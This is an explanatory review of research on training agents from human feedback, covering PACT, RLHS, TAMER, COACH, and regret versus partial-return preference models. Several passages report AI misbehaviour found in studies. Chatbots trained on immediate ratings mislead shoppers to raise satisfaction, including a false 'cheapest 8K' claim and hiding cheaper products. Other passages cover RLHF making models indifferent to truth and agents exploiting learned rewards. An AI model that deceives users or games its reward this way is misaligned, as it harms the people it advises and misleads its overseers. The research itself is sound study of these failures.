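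The PACT method first looks for the mistake that preceded the person's intervention. It uses 20 demonstrations of each task to train a progress model, which estimates how much of the task is complete on a scale from 0 to 1. After an attempt with an intervention, PACT finds the last point before the takeover at which estimated progress dropped by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect segment runs from there until progress starts rising steadily again, or until just before the takeover if it never does.

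PACT then considers two actions at the moment of takeover, the one the person took, a_human, and the one the policy would have taken, a_policy. The person's action should have the higher value. If the agent's current estimates have it the other way round, the size of the error is

A = max[Q(s, a_policy) − Q(s, a_human), 0]

PACT subtracts part of A from the value the agent is learning for each action in the suspect segment. It subtracts all of A for the last action, 22% of A for one in the middle and 5% for the first, because earlier actions are less certain to have caused the intervention. If the estimates already favor the person's action, A is 0 and PACT makes no correction.

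Liu and colleagues tested PACT on five tasks with a real robot arm, such as pressing down a toaster handle and moving a part from one peg to another. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, the method PACT builds on. People controlled the robot for 32.3% of the training steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL. PACT also directly trains the policy to prefer the person's corrections, so not all of the improvement comes from reassigning credit. On a block-insertion task, the success rate after 30 minutes of training was 90% with both parts, 80% without the direct training and 60% without the credit reassignment.

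The correction also changed the value estimates in the suspect segments. HIL-SERL's estimates were above the return the attempt earned by 0.019 to 0.114, depending on the task, while PACT's were below it by 0.042 to 0.152. The return includes the reward from the person's rescue, so an accurate estimate of what the robot would have earned alone could well be lower. PACT's lower estimates therefore may not be an overcorrection.

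Unlike LfDI, PACT doesn't require the person to report anything. Its weakness is the progress model, which Liu and colleagues say can be misled by repetitive movements or by tasks in which progress naturally goes up and down. PACT looks for a drop in progress, so it may miss a plateau, which Teegavarapu and colleagues found can also prompt people to step in. According to *ReF-HIL* (2026), the agent may still undervalue human actions after PACT's correction.

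*Res-HIL* (2026) uses a simpler rule that penalizes a fixed number of steps before a takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. Only the first few takeovers in each attempt count, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. The rule needs no progress model, but it can't penalize a mistake made before those steps.

Teegavarapu and colleagues faced a similar problem because they gave the agent a bonus for steps under human control, to encourage it to explore what the person had done. If the bonus also raised the value of earlier actions, the agent would learn to value the mistakes that made the person intervene. They therefore trained two sets of action values, one with the bonus and one without, and used only the set without it to estimate the value of later steps. This way, the bonus counts for the corrections but not for the actions before them.

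Their recordings also cast doubt on LfDI's assumption that everything the expert does has zero cost. They estimated that reaching the goal took 3.2 times as many steps after a typical correction as after the best available action, and 1.9 times as many for demonstrations.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

The same problem arises when people rate advice. A shopper may be delighted with a chatbot's recommendation, then disappointed when the television arrives. TAMER relied on the trainer to think ahead, but a shopper's expectations come partly from the chatbot she is rating. If the reward is her rating at the end of the conversation, the chatbot can increase it by making her too optimistic.

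*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. It compared ordinary RLHF with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

In their main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three products. It could see a table of their features, but the customer had to ask. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues scored the result as the customer's true utility:

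- 0 if the customer bought nothing,
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement, and
- otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations gave better service. In the immediate condition, it judged them before learning the outcome. In the partial hindsight condition, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

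A chatbot based on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its table did not specify that television's resolution. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended one for $1,438.

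Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two finished chatbots, based on Llama-3-8B, in one of 10 shopping scenarios. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They then rated the service again and decided whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
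| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so they could not be used to tell which chatbot gave better advice. These results are good evidence that the finished models differ in a way that matters to people, but the feedback used for training came from a language model. In a separate check, that model's judgment of which store was better matched the majority of 30 people in all 10 scenarios, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

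### The theoretical argument and its limits

Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of the customer's future utility. The foresight value is the utility she expects after the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility that a separate world model predicts without seeing the conversation. The chatbot's claims still affect what she buys, but they can't affect the simulated facts about the product. An inaccurate world model can therefore make the feedback worse without giving the chatbot a reason to mislead her. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller one, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

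They also calculate how much an evaluator can miss by seeing only the first N steps of the consequences. If each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10 and about 0.05 for N = 50. A long enough view therefore brings the comparison as close as required to one based on all the consequences. But the formula covers only the consequences after the cutoff, not mistakes in the simulation or facts that the evaluator never learns.

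One of the paper's examples shows why unseen facts matter. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models qualified, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and learned that it met the requirement, but had no way to discover the cheaper one. Partial hindsight removed the chatbot's incentive to lie about the product the customer bought, but it still had an incentive to hide the alternatives.

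Liang and colleagues published the work in the *Findings* of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. No independent group seems to have replicated or criticized it yet. The closest follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), shares an author with it. That paper used the same marketplace data and other tests, including a new set of 2,400 scenarios, and found that RLHF made language models more indifferent to the truth. This supports the claim that RLHF can make models less truthful, but provides less evidence on whether hindsight is the best remedy.

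### What waiting gains and costs

Waiting gives a person better evidence about whether the agent's behavior worked, but more actions could then be responsible for the result. A key press in mountain car could refer to about three steps, while an intervention with a 30-step window could refer to any of 30, some of which may have been good decisions. In physical tasks, a person who waits to take over can only demonstrate how to recover.

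The experiments measure these effects separately. In the humanoid experiment, the simulated expert always knew the right action, so waiting could not improve its feedback, and the test measured only the harm from delay. In RLHS, the outcome arrived as soon as the customer had chosen, and the evaluator judged each conversation as a whole, so the experiment measured the benefit of seeing the outcome without the harm from a real delay.

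A customer who rates a chatbot a month after buying a television knows much more about the television, but her rating may also reflect a late delivery or a newer model in the shops. Even if the chatbot's advice was to blame, the rating doesn't show which sentence misled her. Liang and colleagues expect multi-stage processes to need simulations that adapt to the situation, because a single question about the outcome may not capture what caused it.

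## Does human feedback judge one action or everything that follows it?

Even after a program has matched a signal to the right action, it has to decide what the signal measures. Suppose a trainer presses the positive key as the robot turns into a corridor. She may like the turn for its own sake, or expect the corridor to lead to the water, or be pleased that for once the robot avoided the dead end. The agent receives +1 in every case, but the number could stand for

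- the immediate reward, R(s, a), which is what the action is worth by itself;
- the action value, Q(s, a), which also includes everything the trainer expects to follow; or
- the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse the action is than what the agent usually achieves from that state.

An action's advantage depends on the policy it is compared with. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a), compares the action with the best possible policy, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The advantage relative to the agent's current policy can also be positive, because an action may be better than what the agent usually does.

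### How an agent counts the same reward three times

Suppose action a gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Action b is the first of three steps, and only the last gives a reward, of 9. The agent has no choices to make after b. If the trainer doesn't discount the future, a is better by 1. The table shows the signals she would send under each reading, and the totals that two agents would compare.

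| Feedback reports | Signal for a | Signals for b's three steps | Comparison at γ = 0 | Comparison at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 10 | 0, 0, 9 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 9 |
| Action value | 10 | 9, 9, 9 | 10 and 9 | 10 and 27 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1, 0, 0 | 0 and −1 | 0 and −1 |

If the trainer gives action values as feedback, the trainer sends 9 on all three steps, because each of them leads to the reward of 9. A short-sighted agent compares 10 with 9 and correctly chooses a. An undiscounted far-sighted agent adds the signals up to 27 and chooses b, because it counts the same reward three times. With a discount factor γ, the total for b is 9(1 + γ + γ²), so the agent makes the same mistake for any γ above about 0.1, where that total exceeds 10.

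With immediate rewards, the agent should be far-sighted instead. Both agents in the table choose correctly, but the short-sighted one does so by luck, because it ignores the final payment. If that payment were 12, b would be the better action, but the short-sighted agent would still compare 10 with 0 and choose a.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that the discount factor never makes a difference when an agent treats optimal advantages as rewards. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one, so the highest total reward the agent can get from any state is 0. The equation for action value therefore becomes Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × 0.

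TAMER's choice of γ = 0 is therefore right if trainers report action values or optimal advantages, but wrong if they report immediate rewards. Which they report is an empirical question about how people give feedback.

### What trainers report

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues in which people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available. So trainers don't usually seem to report immediate reward, and treating their feedback as if they did could give an agent a reason to stay in states that are worth nothing.

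Some feedback fits none of the three readings. In the cake-baking study, Thomaz and colleagues found that trainers also used reward to guide what the robot would do next, for example by rewarding an object it had not yet picked up. A program that searches past actions for the one being judged will credit this kind of reward to something the robot has already done.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people give the same action the same feedback regardless of how the agent has been behaving. People on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Each participant learned whether the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took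 the shortest permitted route. After every move, the participant set a slider somewhere between punishment (scolding or a mild electric shock) and reward (praise or treats), which the researchers converted to a number from −50 to 50.

The dog behaved as described for two attempts. On the third, it took the detour for every participant, so its first step was always the same action in the same place. That step received average feedback of +9.8 when the dog had been bad before, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. Fatigue can't explain the difference, because everyone was on the third attempt. A human reward model of the form R̂_H(s, a) can't reproduce it either, because it makes only one prediction for each state and action.

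The advantage reading explains why people rewarded the dog for improving and punished it for getting worse. It explains the feedback to the alright dog less well. That dog did exactly what it had done before, so the advantage of its step was 0, yet it received the lowest average feedback. Its average was not significantly different from the good dog's, so their order may be due to chance. But the alright dog's average was clearly below zero, which suggests that participants were also comparing the dog with the route they wanted, or punishing it for failing to improve.

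### COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the assumption that feedback approximates the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH uses the trainer's feedback instead of a critic. When action a in state s draws feedback f, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

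Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is a small learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability of taking the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) prevents an action from becoming more likely merely because the agent takes it often.

This rule works, on average, with either action values or advantages. Suppose an agent chooses between a and b with equal probability, and a single number θ controls the choice. In a standard policy of this kind, ∇π/π is 0.5 after a and −0.5 after b. If we leave out α, action values of 10 and 9 change θ by +5 after a and −4.5 after b, an average of +0.25. The average action value is 9.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and θ rises by 0.25 after either action. The averages are equal because subtracting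 the same amount from the feedback for every action doesn't affect the average change in θ. But with action values θ swings up and down, while with advantages every update makes a more likely. If trainers supply either quantity accurately, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

Advantages also shrink as training succeeds. If the agent chooses a with probability p, its usual result is 9 + p, so the advantage of a is 1 − p. A trainer whose feedback equals the advantage would give 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.1 when p is 0.9, and eventually nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues call this diminishing returns and consider it useful, because the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback without changing the policy. The shrinking advantage is also another possible explanation for the falling reward that Isbell and colleagues saw with Cobot.

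The same action can earn reward early in training and punishment later. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 while the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once the agent nearly always takes the best one. A trainer can use this change to teach a difficult behavior in stages.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, −1 or +4. COACH shifted each signal back by six steps, or 0.198 seconds, and spread it over earlier actions with an eligibility trace. For the +4 signal, the trace faded so slowly that an action a minute earlier still received 83% as much credit as a recent one.

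COACH learned all five test behaviors, each in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it was close. The other two combined skills. In one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then gave +4 feedback. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simple behaviors but neither of the combined ones, and it tended to forget earlier training. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case that shows why. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then rewarded it for driving forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so a single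 ordinary reward fell short of the prediction and lowered it below the one for driving. Under COACH's rule, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

The trainer in these tests was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit. The tests therefore show what a skilled trainer can do with COACH, but not that ordinary trainers would get better results with it than with TAMER.

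### What if the feedback is of another kind?

A designer can't be sure that trainers will report advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* therefore examines three kinds of feedback: immediate reward, advantage over the current policy, and a score of 1 if the agent did what the trainer would have done and 0 if it didn't. It does not examine feedback that reports action values.

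The paper finds a flaw in the original COACH, which has no discount factor of its own. Given immediate rewards, COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it may choose a path with a larger but later reward even in a task where the trainer cares little about the future.

The paper's alternative, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ and credits it in full to every earlier action in the same attempt. Each action is credited with the discounted sum of all the signals from that point on. If the signals are immediate rewards, this sum is the return, as it should be. If they are advantages, the later ones average 0 under the agent's current policy, so including them does no harm. If they are verdicts, the agent gets the highest sum by agreeing with the trainer at every step. However, the proof for verdicts sums over infinitely many steps, so it doesn't cover a task that ends at the goal, where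 an agent might repeat a positive circuit to collect more approval.

| Algorithm | Immediate reward | Verdict | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| COACH | May learn a worse policy if γ < 1 | May learn a worse policy if γ < 1 | Should converge |
| TAMER | Fails | Works if it explores enough | Had difficulty in the test |
| Q-learning | Converges | Converges | Worked in the test, no proof |

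Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimate of each action value towards a target, which is the latest signal plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. When the signal is an advantage, this target changes as the policy changes, which makes a proof hard to find. The test compared E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated 10 by 10 grid, with 10 copies of each agent and 150 attempts per copy. According to the paper, TAMER did well with advantages in other experiments, so its difficulty here may depend on the task.

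The omission of action values matters because E-COACH's method would fail on them. It adds up later signals, so with γ near 1 it would credit b with all three 9s and choose b over a. An algorithm must add up future signals if they are immediate rewards but not if they are action values, so no single discount factor suits both.

### Choosing between two clips

A person can also give feedback by comparing two short clips, or segments, of an agent's behavior, as is common in RLHF. Here too, she might compare only what happens in the clips, or also what she expects to happen afterwards. A program that learns from her choices needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that she will prefer one clip to the other.

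Most systems use the partial-return model, which corresponds to the immediate-reward reading. It assumes that people compare the total reward inside each clip. For two clips, σ₁ and σ₂,

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(Σ r in σ₁ − Σ r in σ₂)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference x into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

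Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a model based on regret, which corresponds to the advantage reading. The regret of a clip is the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and every step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will be evenly split. Moving away lengthens the whole trip from five steps to nine, which is a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the clip where the robot moves towards the goal.

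The models also treat luck differently. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return. If the ticket was a bad bet, the clip also has positive regret, because regret measures the quality of the decision.

### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues tested both models in 2022 with a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount with each move. Participants from Mechanical Turk first learned these amounts, in dollars, and practiced driving the van. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

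The regret model predicted the choices better, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means that the regret model typically gave a probability of 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The improvement is real but small, and much of what people chose remains unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to its start, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

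With only about 18 to 90 preferences, reward functions learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial-return model. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had collected a second round of clips solely to help the partial-return model. Without those clips, it did worse than random driving.

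They also proved that partial return can fail however much data a program has. If each clip is one step long, its partial return is just the immediate reward, which doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, so preferences can't reveal γ. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves preferences between clips of equal length unchanged, but it can turn a task the agent should finish quickly into one it should never finish. With unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, a program can recover the best policies in both cases.

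The delivery game had no randomness, which limits what the results say about people. Without randomness, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − [Σ r + V*(end)]

People will therefore make the same choices whether they judge each decision or add up the clip's rewards and the prospects at its end. The experiment is good evidence that people consider what happens after the clip, but it can't show which of these two judgments they make.

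Other researchers have begun to act on this result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids partial return when simulating people's preferences and compares complete attempts instead of short clips. If two attempts start and end in the same states and involve no chance, the values of those states cancel, so the partial-return and regret models agree. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots and could see each clip's total reward, which was meant as a tiebreaker. In comparisons like those the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This is evidence against partial return but only weak evidence for regret, because a clumsy movement can still be the best one under the true reward.

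Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that the preference model people follow depends partly on how researchers prepare and question them. In one experiment, which again used the delivery game, some of the 124 participants saw each clip's partial return, some saw its regret and the rest saw neither. Participants' choices shifted towards the quantity they were shown, though nobody told them to use it. In another experiment with the same game and 10 people per group, teaching participants to calculate one of the quantities had a similar effect.

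Training in partial return carried over to a new game, but training in regret did not. The participants trained in regret also reported more difficulty concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method tired them out. Simply rewording the question helped in some settings but not others. The results suggest that a designer can choose a reading and ask people to follow it, but that regret, the more far-sighted reading, takes more effort to apply.

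### Whose future is the person imagining?

The regret model assumes that the evaluator knows what the best policy would achieve, but people often want help from an agent when they don't know the best course of action. *SP3O* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a model between partial return and regret, which uses a form of action value but requires the evaluator to know less.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a program can misread a person's preferences when it is wrong about what she believes. In its example, a robot at the left of a grid is looking for treasure on the right. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. She therefore prefers a clip in which it moves left. A program that knows the real layout and assumes she does too can only explain her choice by concluding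 that she values something at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return, Σ r + V(end), where V is the future reward the person expects, whether or not she is right. For a one-step clip, this is the action-value reading. The program learns r and V separately, so it can attribute her mistaken expectations to V and keep r as a record of what she wants. If people compare partial returns instead, the program can learn V = 0, which reduces the score to the partial return. Marklund and Van Roy support the idea with a proof and with simulations in which a program recovered the right reward even from choices based on false beliefs. The simulations don't show that real people choose by bootstrapped return.

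People may also be wrong about the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a person who judges by the optimal advantage will prefer it. If the trained agent drives imperfectly, training on that preference could send it off the cliff. The paper proposes replacing A* in the regret model with the advantage under the policy the person believes the agent will follow.

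Their human study supports this, since changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in the preferences they expressed. In simulations, assuming a perfect agent was often not the best way to judge. Ideally, the person would judge each action by what the agent will be able to do after training, but nobody can know that in advance. Feedback from different stages of training is also harder to use, because a person who has watched an agent improve may start to approve of risks she used to punish.

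### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox and colleagues explained in 2023 why systems that assume partial return work so well even if people's choices reflect regret. Both preference models add up one number per step in each clip and compare the totals, and training finds the numbers that best reproduce people's choices. If those choices follow regret, the best-fitting numbers are optimal advantages, although the system treats them as rewards. The system then maximizes their sum, which does no harm because optimal advantages lead to the right policy at any discount factor. They can even speed up learning, since the best action in each state already has the highest immediate signal.

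The argument is guaranteed to hold only if the learned advantages are exact. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether all the advantages are too high by the same amount. Suppose those in the example are all 1 too high. The signal for a becomes 1, and the signals for b become 0, 1 and 1. An agent with γ = 0 still chooses a, by 1 to 0, but one with γ = 1 now chooses b, by 2 to 1. An error that favors longer sequences can keep an agent from ever finishing, and the opposite error can make it stop too soon.

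Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated training runs, comparing an agent that summed the learned numbers with one that took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent would do better from whether any loop of behavior had a positive total and whether the best policy ended the task. They suggest including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This moves the highest number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. If people do follow regret, it is simpler to take the action with the highest number, as TAMER does.

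Marklund and colleagues describe a more serious version of the problem. A reward function that depends only on the state the agent reaches can't subtract the value of the state the agent just left. It therefore learns the value of each state from far-sighted choices, without the subtraction that makes advantages safe.

In their example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a reward of 20 before returning to the common state. If the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward instead gives the intermediate state a value of 1 because it leads to the goal, completing the cycle earns about 0.21 per step in learned reward, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays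 there and receives a true reward of −1 on every step.

Marklund and colleagues connect this to Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 study of Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder.

### What this means for language models

Knox and colleagues apply their argument to the training of language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. In this training, people compare replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce replies that score highly. Each reply counts as one action, and training uses only that reply's score. In a conversation, this amounts to setting γ to 0, even though a reply affects what the user says next.

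Ignoring later scores is hard to justify on the partial-return view, because a clarifying question may earn little immediate reward but make the rest of the conversation much better. On the regret view, the person who prefers the clarifying question has already taken the rest of the conversation into account. The reward model has therefore learned an advantage, and ignoring later scores is correct. Knox and colleagues point out that the code would be the same under both views.

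Their argument explains how the method could be sound, but they tested it on grids, not language models. It also relies on people foreseeing the consequences of a reply, which the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study often failed to do. Comparisons between two replies to the same prompt can't show which reading is right, because both replies start from the same state, so V* cancels and regret gives the same preference as action value. If nothing follows the reply, immediate reward gives that preference too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly say that the differences between preference models largely disappear in single-step training and would matter more for training on longer tasks.

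The question now matters in practice for longer tasks. Some systems that train models on mathematical reasoning score each step of a solution by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, object that developers often treat these scores as immediate rewards, although they depend on what comes next. The danger is the same as with actions a and b. If the scores are added as rewards, three steps that each have a 90% chance of leading to the right answer total 2.7, while a single step that always leads to it gets 1.

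Kim and colleagues' method, RePO, uses a form of regret instead. It compares the best achievable value with the value of a step under the policy that generated the rest of the solution, so it doesn't assume that a good step was followed by perfect ones. They report consistent improvements on tests of mathematical reasoning and human preference. However, these improvements are only indirect evidence about how people judge. Kim and colleagues rely on earlier work in psychology for the claim that people look ahead and imagine alternatives.

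## How can an agent learn the human's reward and its own policy together?

An agent trained by a human must learn to predict the trainer's reward while already using its predictions to choose actions. Each task affects the other because the trainer judges only the actions the agent takes, and the agent chooses those actions based on its current predictions.

### TAMER step by step

TAMER does both in a single loop. In Knox and Stone's 2009 version, the program goes through the loop once per time step:

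1. It reads any reward the trainer has sent since the previous step.
2. If there is any, it uses that reward as the label for the recent behavior, compares it with what the human reward model predicted, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It observes the current state and predicts the human reward for every action available there.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction and waits for the next step.

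In fast tasks, the program first divides the credit among several steps, as described earlier.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.5 for turning left at a junction and 0.3 for turning right. The robot turns left and the trainer sends −1, so the error is −1.5. If the program corrects a fifth of the error each time, the prediction for turning left falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The next time the robot reaches the junction, it will turn right.

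The new prediction is still far from −1, but it is enough to change the robot's behavior. Knox and Stone point out that the model only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. Training can therefore succeed long before the predictions are accurate.

### Why the highest prediction is often enough

A greedy agent always takes the action that currently looks best. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such an agent can settle on the first action that works and never find a better one, so designers usually make it act at random now and then. In TAMER, the trainer can make a greedy agent explore by punishing an action until its predicted reward drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone found that this produced enough exploration in both Tetris and mountain car.

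A greedy rule works only if the trainer knows that a better option exists. If she doesn't know that turning right leads to a shortcut, she may reward every left turn, and the robot will never turn right. Knox and Stone recommend a less greedy rule for tasks like this.

### The 2009 results

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Each practiced on two agents first, and Knox and Stone report the results for the third. By their third game, these agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent.

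The other methods in the table learned without a trainer.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

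TAMER learned far faster than the others, but three of them eventually scored much higher. The genetic algorithm cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER. The experiment is good evidence that a person can quickly teach an agent to play decently, but TAMER was a poor choice for anyone who wanted the best possible player and could run thousands of games.

Nineteen people trained TAMER agents on the mountain car task for 20 attempts at a time. Knox and Stone compared these agents with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values from the task's own reward. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well over three attempts and another over 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the first version. They also beat the second for the first five attempts, after which the two did about equally well. Performance depended heavily on the trainer, and the agents of the five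 worst trainers did somewhat worse than the second version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15, though four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### VI-TAMER's four processes

TAMER considers only immediate reward. VI-TAMER, the algorithm behind Knox and Stone's web maze, keeps TAMER's human reward model but adds planning, so the designer can choose any discount factor. "VI" stands for value iteration, a standard method of calculating the value of every state from a reward function and a transition model. Four processes run in parallel:

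- **Acting.** The agent takes the action with the highest action value, calculated with R̂_H in place of R. It adds the step to a list of recent steps, with a label of 0.
- **Distributing reward.** When the trainer presses a key, the program divides the reward among the recent steps and adds each share to that step's label.
- **Updating the reward model.** Once a step is too old to receive any more reward, the program trains the human reward model on its label and removes the step from the list.
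- **Value iteration.** The program repeatedly recalculates the value of every state, using the latest human reward model.

In the maze, the program also trained on steps that received no reward, which kept their label of 0. The trainer's silence therefore moved predictions towards 0, whereas the 2009 algorithm ignored silence.

Value iteration applies one formula, the Bellman update, to each state in turn:

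V(s) ← max over a of [R̂_H(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

The expression in brackets is the action value, so each state takes the value of its best action.

Suppose a robot can go left or right and can't turn back. The model predicts a reward of 0.5 for going left and 0.2 for going right. The left cell has a value of 1, the right cell has a value of 2, and γ is 0.9. Going left is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and going right is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.0. The update sets the value of the robot's cell to 2.0, and the robot goes right.

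The right-hand cell has a value of 2 because the only move from it has a predicted reward of 1.1 and leads to a cell with a value of 1. Suppose the trainer punishes that move until its predicted reward falls to 0.1. The next updates reduce the value of the right-hand cell to 0.1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.0, and the value of going right to 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0, or 1.1. Going left is still worth 1.4, so the robot goes left next time, even though the trainer punished a move in a different cell. A TAMER agent would have gone left both before and after the punishment, because going left has a predicted reward of 0.5 and going right only 0.2.

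### Forty rounds of planning per move

In the maze, VI-TAMER updated the value of all 30 cells every 20 milliseconds. The robot moved about every 800 milliseconds, so VI-TAMER completed about 40 of these sweeps per move.

Knox and Stone wanted to know how the discount factor affects what a robot learns. A robot might fail to find the water because of its learning objective, or because it is acting on values that the program hasn't finished calculating. Frequent sweeps make the second explanation unlikely. Each sweep spreads the effect of a change at least one cell further, so a change at the water can affect the value of the start, 19 moves away, in less than half a second. They report that the robot's behavior lagged behind changes in the reward model by a few moves at most. They could therefore attribute differences between robots to the learning objective.

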